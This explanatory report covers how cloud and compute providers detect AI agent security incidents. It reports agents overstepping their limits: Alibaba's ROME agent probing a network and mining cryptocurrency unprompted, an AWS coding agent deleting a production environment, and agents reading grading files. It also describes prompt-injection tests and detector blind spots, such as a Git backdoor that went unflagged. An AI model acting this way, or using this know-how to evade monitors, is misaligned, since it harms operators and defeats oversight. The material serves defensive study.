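# How compute and cloud providers can detect AI agent security incidents, and the standards proposed for it

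## Who runs an AI agent, and what each party can see

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model takes actions through tools, such as running code or calling web services, over many steps. Coding agents write and run software, browsing agents navigate websites, and other agents are built into office products and handle email or customer requests. Many agents run on computers that don't belong to the person who set the task. A compute provider rents out the machines that AI runs on. A cloud provider does this and also sells storage, identity management, logging and hosted software. The best-known cloud providers are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

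When an AI agent causes a security incident, compute and cloud providers hold some of the evidence as telemetry, the records a system produces about its own activity. How much telemetry they hold, and whether it is enough to tell an incident from ordinary work, depends on which company runs each part of the agent.

### The pieces of an agent, and one task followed through them

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into layers: the model, the guardrails that limit what the agent can reach, the harness, and the tools. The harness is the software around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls and records them. A model on its own only produces text. The harness has to pick a command out of that text and execute it before the agent can act, which is why the Forum regards the harness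 as a natural place for logging and enforcement.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) follows one small task from start to finish. The agent had to list the invented references in a bibliography that also contained real ones. Its harness was codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and its model was glm-5.3-flash, from Z.ai. The harness sent the task to the model, which answered with a shell command to print the instructions and the bibliography. The harness ran the command inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that is usually a container or a small virtual machine, and sent the output back. Three entries had odd-looking identifiers. The model requested a lookup at Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and got only loose matches. Web searches on Bing and DuckDuckGo returned nothing usable. The harness then wrote the three titles into an answer file, and the answer was correct.

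In a commercial setting, each party to this job would see a different part of it. The company serving the model would receive all the text, including the bibliography, each command and each result. It would see the request to contact Crossref and the text that supposedly came back, but would not observe Crossref itself. The harness operator would have the same exchange in its own log, which researchers call the trajectory. The sandbox host could record every program, file and network address involved. The cloud provider beneath the sandbox host would know that a customer's virtual machine was busy for a few minutes and sent traffic to a handful of addresses. A firm renting out the AI chips that run the model would know even less, and Crossref would see only the queries it received.

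One company can fill several of these roles at once. Taken separately, the views are roughly these:

| Party | What it sees | What it does not see | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (runs the model and sells access to it) | Prompts, outputs, the tool calls the model asks for, times, the account | What a command did when it ran; files and hosts that a script touched | The model provider, unless the customer has switched logging off |
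| Harness operator | Instructions, tool calls and the results that came back | What happens inside a script that a tool call starts | Usually the customer; a software vendor, if the agent is part of its product |
| Sandbox or container host | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Why the agent did any of it | Whoever runs the sandbox: the customer or a cloud's agent platform |
| Cloud provider | Customer identity, billing, calls to its own services, network connections, machine load | By default, activity inside the customer's operating system; encrypted content | Split: the provider generates the records, the customer often has to turn them on |
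| Chip rental firm | Customer identity, payment, chip use, traffic volume | Prompts, outputs, the purpose of the work | The rental firm, for its own machines |
| Outside service acted upon | Requests, source addresses and accounts, the damage | The model, the session and the person behind the agent | The service itself |

A cloud audit log records calls to the cloud's own services, such as creating a machine, reading a storage area or changing a permission, along with the time and the identity used. A network log records which address contacted which, when, and how much data passed. Neither log normally contains what the agent read or wrote.

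After an incident, the most trouble comes from the split between what the model provider can see and what the outside service can see. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) calls this the observability gap. The service can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it, while the model provider has the account and the conversation but can't see the agent's actions. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, each company investigated its own side of the incident, and nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to find out whom to contact.

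Chocron and colleagues propose using a planted marker to find an agent in a model provider's logs. An authority acting for the victim puts a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it, then asks the model provider to search its logs for that string within a narrow time window. An operator who expects this can remove the string by paraphrasing everything the agent reads. For hostile operators, the marker is instead a combination of properties that the agent needs for its job, such as the topic and tone of a phone call, so that removing the marker also spoils the job. The method works only if the model provider keeps logs. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own infrastructure.

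### Hijacked agents, attackers' agents and uninstructed agents

An agent security incident can begin in three ways. First, an attacker can hijack somebody else's agent, typically through prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions hidden in a web page, email or file it reads. In the s1ngularity attack of September 2025, attackers used their targets' own agents to extract data, according to a report on detecting offensive agents by Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026). Second, an attacker can run their own agent. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. Third, an agent can do harm that nobody asked for. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, describes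 an AWS coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix. In December 2025 it deleted and rebuilt a production environment, and the service was down for 13 hours.

Official definitions don't match these categories. The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers hijacked agents and excludes people who use agents to attack others. The Forum notes that much of its advice also applies to accidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the US agencies that issued guidance in October 2026 count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversary directed it, so an agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as instructed.

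The owner of a hijacked agent is a victim and will welcome a warning from the compute provider. The owner of an attacking agent is the attacker and has every reason to hide and withhold logs. If an agent acts without instructions, the customer is honest but may not know that anything has happened. Detection that relies on the customer's help therefore works well for hijackings, inconsistently for uninstructed actions and not at all for attackers.

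### Three ways to run the same agent

How many companies are in a position to notice depends above all on where the model runs.

Chocron and colleagues describe calling a hosted model through an API (a programming interface that software uses over the internet) as the default way to deploy a capable agent. The host is often the model's maker. The customer runs the harness and tools on machines it chooses, and the harness calls the model provider for each reasoning step. With Claude Code, for example, commands run in the customer's terminal, while the model runs at Anthropic. If that terminal is on a rented machine, the machine's compute provider can see regular connections to Anthropic's addresses. A security director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called monitoring such traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", because few providers run frontier models.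 Such monitoring may still be of limited use. The same study notes that so much legitimate software now makes these calls that volume alone proves nothing, and only odd timing or unusual scale stands out.

The model provider may not have a full view either. Bollinger and colleagues report that some providers let enterprise customers disable all logging of inputs and outputs. According to *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026), an organisation that uses a managed model has no access to the model's weights or internal traces and no independent view of the machines that serve it, though it may be able to log tool calls at its own gateway.

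The second arrangement is an agent platform hosted by a cloud provider, such as Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry or Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. Here a single company can serve the model, run the sandbox and own the machines, so it could in principle link prompts, actions and billing accounts. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of agent runs, all three clouds offer logs of each model call, reasoning traces, and dashboards for following an agent's steps. They have converged on the same open conventions for formatting these records, but each mainly observes its own runtime. None of them signs the individual records or chains them together cryptographically, so an investigator cannot later prove that nobody altered them. AWS's audit log, CloudTrail, comes closest. It has signed digests for verifying the delivery of records about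 API calls, but these don't cover the prompts and responses of an agent run.

Companies also use agents that are built into other firms' software products, in which case the vendor holds the full telemetry. According to Bollinger and colleagues, each client gets a filtered view of its own activity, and only the vendor can compare activity across clients.

The remaining arrangement is an open-weight model on rented chips. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. A customer who rents machines with AI chips and installs such a model there has no model provider. No AI company receives the prompts, and none has an account to suspend. Apart from the services that the agent touches, the compute provider may be the only outsider with any record that the agent exists. (Reaching an open-weight model through a hosting service such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI is different,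 because the service then receives the calls and ties them to an account, just as a model's maker would.)

High hardware requirements push open-weight agents towards compute providers. One interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* put the minimum for a frontier-capable system at eight to sixteen AI chips, and at seventy-two or more for some designs, and people tend to rent machines of that size. Several of the experts interviewed were unimpressed by models on home computers, and one engineer called them "really not that smart". But smaller open-weight models already do useful work. Bühler and colleagues gave the same 77 tasks, three times each, to three models in the codex harness. OpenAI's mid-tier gpt-5.6-terra succeeded in all three attempts on 40 tasks. Two open-weight models built for speed, glm-5.3-flash and deepseek-v4-flash, did so on 21 and 27 tasks respectively.

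The companies at this end of the market also vary in their security capabilities. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer clouds that specialise in AI may lack the mature security operations of the large providers. An agent that few parties can observe may therefore also depend on a provider with less experience of detecting incidents.

### What compute providers can add

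The best argument for origin-point detection, or spotting harmful agent activity where it runs instead of where it causes damage, is that the machine keeps records that the agent did not write. Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy to use these records. In one example, they alter the instructions that accompany the bibliography task so that the agent runs a script described as refreshing a cache. The script sends the user's private keys to an outside address and then carries out the expected check. The trajectory has a single line for all this, recording that a script ran and finished without error. The log of system calls, which are programs' requests to the operating system, records the script starting, the key file opening and the connection going out.

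They then tested the idea on five such attacks: data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and a backdoor. They ran each test five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. Fixed rules applied to the system calls caught 14 of the 18, with no false alarms in the other 32 runs. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test, but the same kind of records showed activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, mostly unrequested contact with outside services. In 6 of the 88, the agent had read the files used for grading.

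These results are good, but the test conditions were favorable. The researchers had decided in advance which folder the agent should write to and which hosts it should contact. A cloud provider with thousands of customers has no such list for any of them. A bigger problem is that AgentSpy's sensors ran inside the agent's virtual machine, which the customer usually controls when the machine is rented. The experiment therefore makes a strong case for system-level records, but a weaker one for having the compute provider collect them.

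Independence from the operator is also useful because operators can be slow to notice incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga cites Anthropic's admission that a false tip from one of its models to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. He concludes that companies should treat an agent's account of itself as only a claim. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he sells detection products, but Bühler and colleagues' one-line trajectory supports it.

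A compute provider has many customers, so it may recognise the same address or pattern of work in several accounts when each customer sees only one odd event. Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe that attackers already spread the steps of an operation over several models and platforms, and they conclude that no single vantage point will gather enough data. This is a reason to involve compute providers, but it also means that no one provider should be expected to see a whole attack.

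Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that compute providers have, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Providers could probably use these to tell whether a job is training a model or running one, and how much computing it has used. After an incident, the same records link an internet address to a paying customer. This matters most for open-weight agents, because no AI company has an account to look up.

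Their analysis, though, concerns frontier models and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. An agent's workload is far smaller. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent might produce five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, costing about 75 dollars. Methods for detecting a giant training run will not detect a workload of that size. The identity records remain useful for finding out whose machine was involved after someone else has reported an incident.

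Finally, a compute provider can shut down the machine an agent runs on. An outside service can only block the agent's access to that service, and the agent may move on to another. Heim and colleagues list disabling AI systems that behave uncontrollably, like a computer worm, among the possible uses of this power. However, participants at a workshop of the US standards agency NIST warned that isolating one host may not contain a compromised agent with access to several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Somebody also has to revoke the agent's credentials, which may belong to other companies.

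### Why the view from the machine room is partial

Cloud contracts divide security duties between provider and customer, and this division largely determines what each can see. AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the usual split, in which the provider is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud. The exact boundary depends on the product. A customer who rents bare machines (infrastructure as a service) manages the operating system. On a managed platform, as Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* explains, the provider takes over the operating system and runtime, and with finished software it takes over the whole application stack. The customer remains responsible for data and access in every case. Microsoft applies the same model to AI services, and the *Shared Responsibility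 Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, extends it to five layers.

A cloud provider sees the least on bare rented machines, which is a problem for detection because open-weight agents run there without a model provider. It sees the most on its own agent platform, where it may also be serving the model and has plenty of other evidence. Packt's *Forensic triage collections*, a chapter for incident responders, notes that cloud logs by default cover infrastructure and services but not the detail of what users and programs do inside the operating system, where most signs of an intrusion appear. Security software that reports back to the cloud can supply that detail if the customer installs it, but an attacker who rents the machine will not install it.

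Even the cloud's own logs can miss activity, depending on their settings. The NSA's *Manage Cloud Logs for Effective Threat Hunting* (2024) says that during the SolarWinds intrusions, Russian operators used cloud APIs to add credentials and extract data, which kept their activity out of the conventional web console logs. The agency advises customers to enable or add logging for their critical applications. Agents routinely act through APIs, so a customer who has not followed that advice will have few records to give an investigator.

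Encryption further limits what a provider can see. Traffic to a model provider or a website is normally encrypted, so a network log shows its destination, time and volume but not its content. With confidential computing, the processor also protects a virtual machine's memory while it is in use, so that even the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine among cloud customers, cannot read it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) requires this for agents that handle sensitive data, so that their work stays confidential and intact even if the cloud infrastructure is compromised. A bank that runs an agent on client accounts has good reason to want this protection, but an attacker would get it too. Heim and colleagues suggest that, with more research, confidential computing might let a customer prove specific facts about a workload without revealing the data. That would give the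 provider assurances about honest customers, but it would do little about customers who decline to prove anything, unless proof became a condition of renting.

Contracts and privacy law would limit what providers can inspect even if they had the technical means. Heim and colleagues judge that providers cannot currently verify the finer properties of a workload, such as which training data it uses, without direct access to customer code and data. Customers rent machines expecting the provider not to read their files, and data protection rules such as the EU's GDPR reinforce that expectation. Providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material, so the barrier is not absolute. But searching for "an agent doing something it should not" is much broader than searching for known illegal images, and would mean inspecting a great deal of innocent work.

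Some agents run without an outside compute provider. When a model runs on the operator's own hardware, Bollinger and colleagues find no billing relationship and no third party with any visibility. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry about a future in which sophisticated attacks come from private machines that no cloud host can switch off. Heim and colleagues note that several of the most advanced AI developers run their own data centres or are part of a cloud company. In those cases, the compute provider that might have served as an outside observer belongs to the same firm as the developer.

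The hardest limit is that records of processes and connections do not show intent, and it would remain even if every log were open. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes another system for monitoring agents from outside, calls this the semantic gap between what an agent is trying to do and the low-level actions that result. Bühler and colleagues recount an example from the cases that OpenAI began disclosing in September 2026. An agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In a network log, that upload would look the same as theft or a programmer sharing a snippet with a colleague.

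AgentSpy also missed four attacks, all of them runs of the backdoor, a script that added an attacker's address to the settings of Git, the tool programmers use to store and exchange code. The change was inside the permitted folder and sent nothing over the network, so no rule applied. The harm would have come later, with the next upload of code. The AWS outage would have been as hard to flag, because the agent had permission to work on that environment and engineers do delete and rebuild environments on purpose.

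Providers can look for anomalies, meaning activity that is unusual for the account. But a security engineer in Bollinger and colleagues' study said of years of attempts to flag odd server and browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures of known threats had worked better. However, Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect offensive agents to vary their code and tactics so much that a signature will not stay useful for long.

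Participants at the NIST workshop warned that conventional monitoring of networks, machines and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. They asked for "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of what happens in the model and harness between instruction and action. A model provider or hosted agent platform could supply much of this. When a customer runs an open-weight model on rented chips, only the customer could switch this telemetry on.

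## Alibaba's ROME agent and the detection tools of cloud providers

Some time before the end of 2025, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged strange traffic from servers on which an Alibaba research team was training an AI agent. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but later reported that the agent had probed the internal network and used AI chips to mine cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. Ordinary cloud security equipment detected the traffic, but the developers needed their own logs to trace it to the agent.

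### From the firewall alarm to the agent

*Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025), a long technical report on how the team built the agent's model, ROME, describes the incident in two paragraphs. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task in a sandbox and the training software scores the attempt, then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The team's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once and includes a proxy that controls each sandbox's outgoing connections. The team does not say which rules the proxy was enforcing during the incident.

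Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which the provider runs to filter customers' traffic, flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining traffic. Both are common signs of a break-in, so the team first suspected that an outsider had got in or that someone had misconfigured the rules for outgoing traffic.

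The violations then recurred across several training runs, at no particular time of day. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system records and training logs, and found that the odd traffic consistently occurred during episodes when the agent was calling tools and running code. According to the model logs for those episodes, the agent started the tool calls that led to the connections. In the most serious instance, it opened a remote-access link from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address.

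Reading the model logs was probably the decisive step. An agent in training calls tools constantly, and if thousands of copies are running, at least one is calling a tool at almost any moment. Matching timestamps can narrow the search to a few episodes, but confirming that the agent issued the commands requires finding them in its logs.

The firewall had no record of those commands, so its alerts alone could not have identified the agent. The Alibaba team also had the training logs. If an outside customer had been renting the servers, Alibaba Cloud would have had to ask that customer for the logs.

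### Doubts about the ROME account

Wang and colleagues give no dates, logs or amounts, so a reader cannot tell how long the agent had been mining before the first alert, how much chip time it used, or whether it got into any internal machine. The paper therefore lacks the most useful number for judging the firewall, which is the delay between the first bad action and the alarm. The team later went through the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the unsafe behaviour into categories, but it published the categories without counts.

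It is not certain that ROME was the model responsible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* noticed that Wang and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning but describe it in the part of their report about preparing training data. They also write that stronger "teacher" models, including a large Qwen model and Anthropic's Claude, generated many of the example runs that ROME learned from, so one of those models may have done the mining.

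The agent's motive is also unknown. The LessWrong post claims that the agent decided money would help it finish its task, but other commenters pointed out that this claim does not come from Wang and colleagues, who write only that the prompts did not request mining and the tasks did not require it. That does not rule out a hijacking, because instructions can also reach an agent through the files it reads, and the team built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a related warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response centre, that malicious add-ons for AI systems can trick users into running mining programs.

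A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quotes a different account from a post on X, described as Alibaba's follow-up. In that account, a model investigating high processor use on a server decided to simulate a miner as part of the exercise. According to the post, safety monitoring caught the simulation immediately and nothing left an isolated sandbox. This is hard to reconcile with the link to an outside address, the repeated violations over several runs and the period spent looking for the wrong cause. The attribution to Alibaba is second-hand, and the research team's report deserves more weight, but the details of the incident remain uncertain. When Axios reported the case in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions.

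In both versions, automated monitoring raised the alarm. The case also shows how slowly news of such incidents can reach other companies. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the team first published its report in December and revised it in January. Axios reported the incident on 7 March 2026. Until then, another cloud provider would have had to find the passage on page 15 of a paper about training methods.

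### Google's detectors for hosted agents

Alibaba Cloud's firewall detected ROME's activity without any agent-specific features. Google, AWS and Microsoft now sell detection services meant for agents, and Google publishes the most detailed list of what its service detects.

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that monitors agents customers run on Agent Runtime, Google's hosting platform for agents. While an agent works, a watcher process collects information about programs, scripts and software libraries. Google compares some of this information with lists of known malicious files and web addresses, and uses language-processing models to classify Bash and Python scripts. If the service identifies an incident, it sends a finding in near-real time to the customer's Security Command Center, Google's security dashboard.

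Google lists 35 of these runtime detectors. A second set, the control-plane detectors, uses audit logs and the agent's own output logs to cover areas such as permissions and database exports. Google labels every detector in both sets a preview. The table groups most of them by class. The innocent causes it gives are illustrations and do not come from Google.

| Class of finding | What sets it off | A possible innocent cause |
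|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The agent scans network ports, or its account looks up its own permissions | The agent is working out why a connection failed |
| Initial access | Repeated permission refusals across several services | A badly configured agent keeps retrying |
| Credential access | A command searches for passwords, encryption keys or cloud credentials | The agent is looking for a key it is allowed to use |
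| Execution | A known malicious program, an attack tool, an attempt to leave the container | A security team is testing its own systems |
| Defence evasion | A program disguised as plain text, or a compiler starting in the container | A coding agent is compiling code |
| Privilege escalation | Known exploits, or one account creating access tokens for another | An administrator set up shared access on purpose |
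| Command and control | A tool that hides messages inside other files | Research on digital watermarks |
| Exfiltration | A file-copying tool, or a database export to outside storage | A routine delivery of data to a partner |
| Impact | Destructive commands, bulk deletion, mining traffic | The agent is clearing out temporary files |

A few detectors stand outside these classes, including one for a "reverse shell", a connection that lets somebody elsewhere type commands into the machine.

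Google's detection service looks for activity similar to much of what the ROME team reported, including port scanning and the use of Stratum, a protocol common in mining software. But the service covers agents on Google's hosting platform, whereas ROME was in training on servers that its developers managed themselves. By default, Google rates port scanning and most other control-plane findings as low severity. It gives a high rating to some exports of a customer's data to outside or public storage, and to an agent's account looking up its own permissions without authorisation. An analyst who sorts findings by severity might therefore reach a port scan late or not at all.

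The service has two gaps that matter for investigations. The watcher can take up to a minute to start, so it may miss the beginning of a task or all of a very short one. Google also keeps no records of events that the service classifies as harmless. This protects customers' privacy, but the ROME team worked out what had happened by reviewing old records, and a Google customer in the same position would need to have kept its own.

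The control-plane detectors are on by default. Google doesn't say in its overview whether the runtime detectors are too. It also gives no detection or false-alarm rates and cites no outside test, so customers have to trust that the detectors work well.

### What AWS and Microsoft offer

AWS spreads detection across several parts of GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. The newest part, AI Protection, launched on 14 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS Security Hub expands coverage to Microsoft Azure* (2026). AI Protection produces three kinds of finding, according to AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection*. The first covers model calls that are unusual for the account, such as calls from an unfamiliar internet address or to a model the account does not normally use. The second covers "cost harvesting", in which an attacker sends expensive inputs to run up the victim's bill. The third covers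 direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's own prompt tries to override the model's instructions. This finding works only if the customer also uses Bedrock Guardrails, a separate AWS filter for prompts.

These findings cover calls to a model. ROME's misbehaviour was in what its commands then did on the servers and the network, and AWS has other GuardDuty plans for that kind of activity. Lambda Protection can flag mining traffic, or contact with an attacker's servers, from code that an agent runs on AWS's Lambda service. AWS notes that a supply-chain attack or "complex prompting" could cause either. Runtime Monitoring watches servers and containers, and AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds sensitive file modification threat detections* (2026) announced new alerts for changes to system files such as authentication settings and logs. The basic plan detects attempts to disable defences, such as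 removing a model's guardrails or switching off the logging of its calls.

AI Protection is off until the customer turns it on, and AWS charges by the volume of log data it analyses. AWS says an administrator can enable it for all of a company's accounts at once. GuardDuty then creates its own feed of log events, with settings that the account owner cannot change, and sends its findings to the customer. Detection therefore does not depend on the customer having configured its logs properly, which removes one common cause of missing evidence.

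AWS gives no accuracy figures for AI Protection in its documentation. Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) records a practitioner's trial on launch day, in which he switched the service on, attacked a Bedrock model with a prompt injection and got an alert. The trial shows that the service can detect a deliberate test attack, but measuring how often it misses real attacks or raises false alarms would take a much larger test.

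Another AWS product helps customers locate their AI, a step that comes before detection. According to Cloud Wars, Security Hub AI Inventory finds models that customers host themselves on AWS and workloads that call outside model services. This could be valuable for open-weight agents. A customer could compare the list with what its staff say they are running and investigate any differences.

Yura Lee (2026), in *Microsoft Defender for Cloud Customer Newsletter*, announced a March public preview of Microsoft's threat protection for agents built with Foundry, the company's AI development platform. According to the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft moved the agent features from its Defender products to Agent 365, a separate service, on 1 July, and customers must now license Agent 365, at a higher cost, to get comparable features. Microsoft says Agent 365 covers agents from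 Foundry, its Copilot Studio tool and third parties.

Customers who relied on the old alerts had to rebuild part of their monitoring. *Transition agent security to Agent 365* says that threat-detection alerts move to Agent 365's logs, which start automatically with the licence. Alerts about actions that a protection rule audited or blocked become entries in a searchable table, and Microsoft advises customers to build their own detections from it. A company that buys the licence and does nothing more would therefore have a record of blocked actions, but perhaps nobody would check it.

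| Service | On by default? | Who receives the alert | Evidence of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Platform Threat Detection | Control-plane detectors yes; no default given for runtime detectors | The customer, in Security Command Center | No rates or outside test in Google's overview |
| AWS GuardDuty AI Protection | No | The customer's GuardDuty account | No rates in AWS's documentation; one practitioner's trial |
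| Microsoft Agent 365 | Logs start with a paid licence | The customer's security staff, through logs and tables | No rates in the preview announcement |

In all three cases the customer gets the alert, which doesn't help if the customer is the attacker. To catch someone who rents machines to run a hacking agent, a cloud provider needs its own sources of information.

### MadPot and other decoys

One such source is Amazon's MadPot, a network of decoy servers, or honeypots. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe it as tens of thousands of sensors that imitate cloud workloads, gather intelligence about their attackers and feed an automated defensive response. The technique dates back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used bait to track a hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A decoy can be as simple as a fake password that raises an alarm when someone tries it,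 or as elaborate as a working computer system that an intruder can explore while defenders record what they do.

A decoy has no legitimate users, so any contact with it is suspicious. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore expect decoys to produce almost no false alarms. However, decoys such as MadPot sensors detect only the attackers who happen to find them, so they would miss an agent that goes straight to one company's database.

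An ordinary decoy also doesn't reveal whether its visitor is an AI agent, a person or a simple scanning program. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, built a decoy to tell them apart, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues summarise the results. Palisade added hidden instructions to the text that visitors see in Cowrie, an existing decoy that imitates a remote login service. A language model may follow such instructions, while a scanning program ignores them and a human attacker is unlikely to comply. The decoy also timed the replies, because agents answer much faster than people. By early 2026 it had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen came from possible AI agents, and three of those both followed the hidden instructions and replied as quickly as an agent would.

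These figures are probably more useful for demonstrating the method than for estimating how many hacking agents exist. The decoy was a low-value target that mostly drew opportunistic scanning, and it could detect only fully autonomous agents. Nobody can tell from these figures how many agents were attacking more valuable systems, with or without a human in charge.

Decoys may also work on agents that nobody told to attack a target. According to Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, Tencent admitted in October that AI agents it was testing had made more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents were trying to find out which gate people use at a zoo. Researchers hid a message for them, and they replied.

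Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest detecting agents that escape their operators' control by placing decoys beside the AI chips, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets such agents would need. They call the idea speculative. The ROME incident makes it slightly less speculative, since an agent that was probing an internal network might well have run into a fake server there. The decoy's alert would have come from inside the network and could have recorded what the agent tried to do on arrival. It would not have settled whether a person was behind the agent's actions, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

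The claim that decoys cause almost no false alarms may also need some adjusting for agents. A human employee rarely connects to a decoy server by accident, but an agent with a vague task and plenty of time may try every server it can reach, without being told to attack and without doing damage. The alert would be correct, since something had touched the decoy, but the security team would still have to decide whether it mattered.

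### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Malicious activity is harder to detect by monitoring real workloads than by using decoys, because nearly all real workloads are benign. In a made-up example, a cloud provider runs 1,000,000 workloads in a day, 10 of which are malicious. Its detector is very good, catching 90% of the malicious workloads and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest.

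It will catch 9 of the 10 malicious workloads. It will also flag 0.1% of the 999,990 innocent ones, which comes to about 1,000. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

or roughly one in 112. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert, a single day's alerts take about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour shifts, to find nine bad workloads. And this is for one detector. With 35 detectors, the length of Google's runtime list, and the same false-alarm rate for each, the provider would get about 35,000 false alerts a day.

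A sharper eye for attacks hardly helps. The table shows what happens when the provider changes one thing at a time.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches all 10 malicious workloads | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The false-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| The provider also requires a second sign, present in 80% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones | 7 | 10 | 42% |

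Requiring the second sign makes the provider miss two real cases but removes 990 false alarms. This works only if the two signs are independent. A company testing its own security will scan ports, run attack tools and search for passwords, all for the same innocent reason, so counting each sign as separate evidence makes the company look guiltier than it should.

Small experiments can't show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough for a cloud provider. Bühler and colleagues' system-call rules raised no false alarms in 32 clean runs, which is encouraging, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would do the same about one time in twenty. At a million workloads, 9% means 90,000 false alerts. Showing with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm. A cloud provider runs that many innocent workloads within hours, so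 it could measure its own false-alarm rate and publish it.

The usefulness of a second sign depends on the customer. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026) gives the examples of signing in without a second proof of identity and switching off network logs, which point to an intruder in some accounts but are routine in others. AWS therefore leaves these rules off by default, lets customers enable them where the activity would be unexpected, and offers a trial mode to see how many alerts they produce. Similarly, an alert that an agent has started a compiler is noise on a coding platform, but worth investigating if the agent's job is to answer customers' questions about parcels.

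Providers can also combine weak signs over time. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection now supports Amazon EC2 and Amazon ECS* (2025) describes a service that combines network activity, running programs, malware and calls to AWS's own services into one critical finding. A search for credentials followed by an unfamiliar network connection and a large upload is far more suspicious than any one of the three. Records of addresses that have attacked decoys such as MadPot's can add a sign from outside the customer's machine. The ROME team took a second look for a similar reason. A misconfigured rule could have explained one burst of odd traffic, but the same traffic over several runs, always while the agent was executing code, was much harder to explain.

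The most useful context for interpreting a workload's activity is often its intended purpose, which the customer usually knows better than the provider. Mining traffic would have been normal if Alibaba Cloud had rented the same chips to a cryptocurrency mining company, but on servers reserved for training a model, it was a strong sign that something was wrong. A provider could ask customers to declare what a group of machines is for and flag activity that doesn't match. Attackers would lie, but they would then have to keep their traffic consistent with the purpose they declared.

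AI can also sort the alerts. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026) introduces a tool that checks a finding against the last 90 days of related activity and rates how likely it is to be a real threat. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that in one exercise CyberAlly, a research system trained on two years of incidents, halved the number of alerts that needed human review and cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes. They also warn that a triage system may learn to reduce the number of alerts even when that means missing attacks, or may be manipulated by a prompt injection in the material it reviews. In the example above, halving the number of alerts would still leave about 500 a day for people to read.

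## Attacks spread over several models: the GTG-1002 and FortiGate campaigns

Model providers can also detect attacks. In September 2025, Anthropic used its own records to find an espionage campaign whose attackers had done most of their work through its coding agent, Claude Code. In two campaigns that came to light in February 2026, attackers used models from more than one company, and outsiders worked out what had happened.

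### GTG-1002, seen from one company's logs

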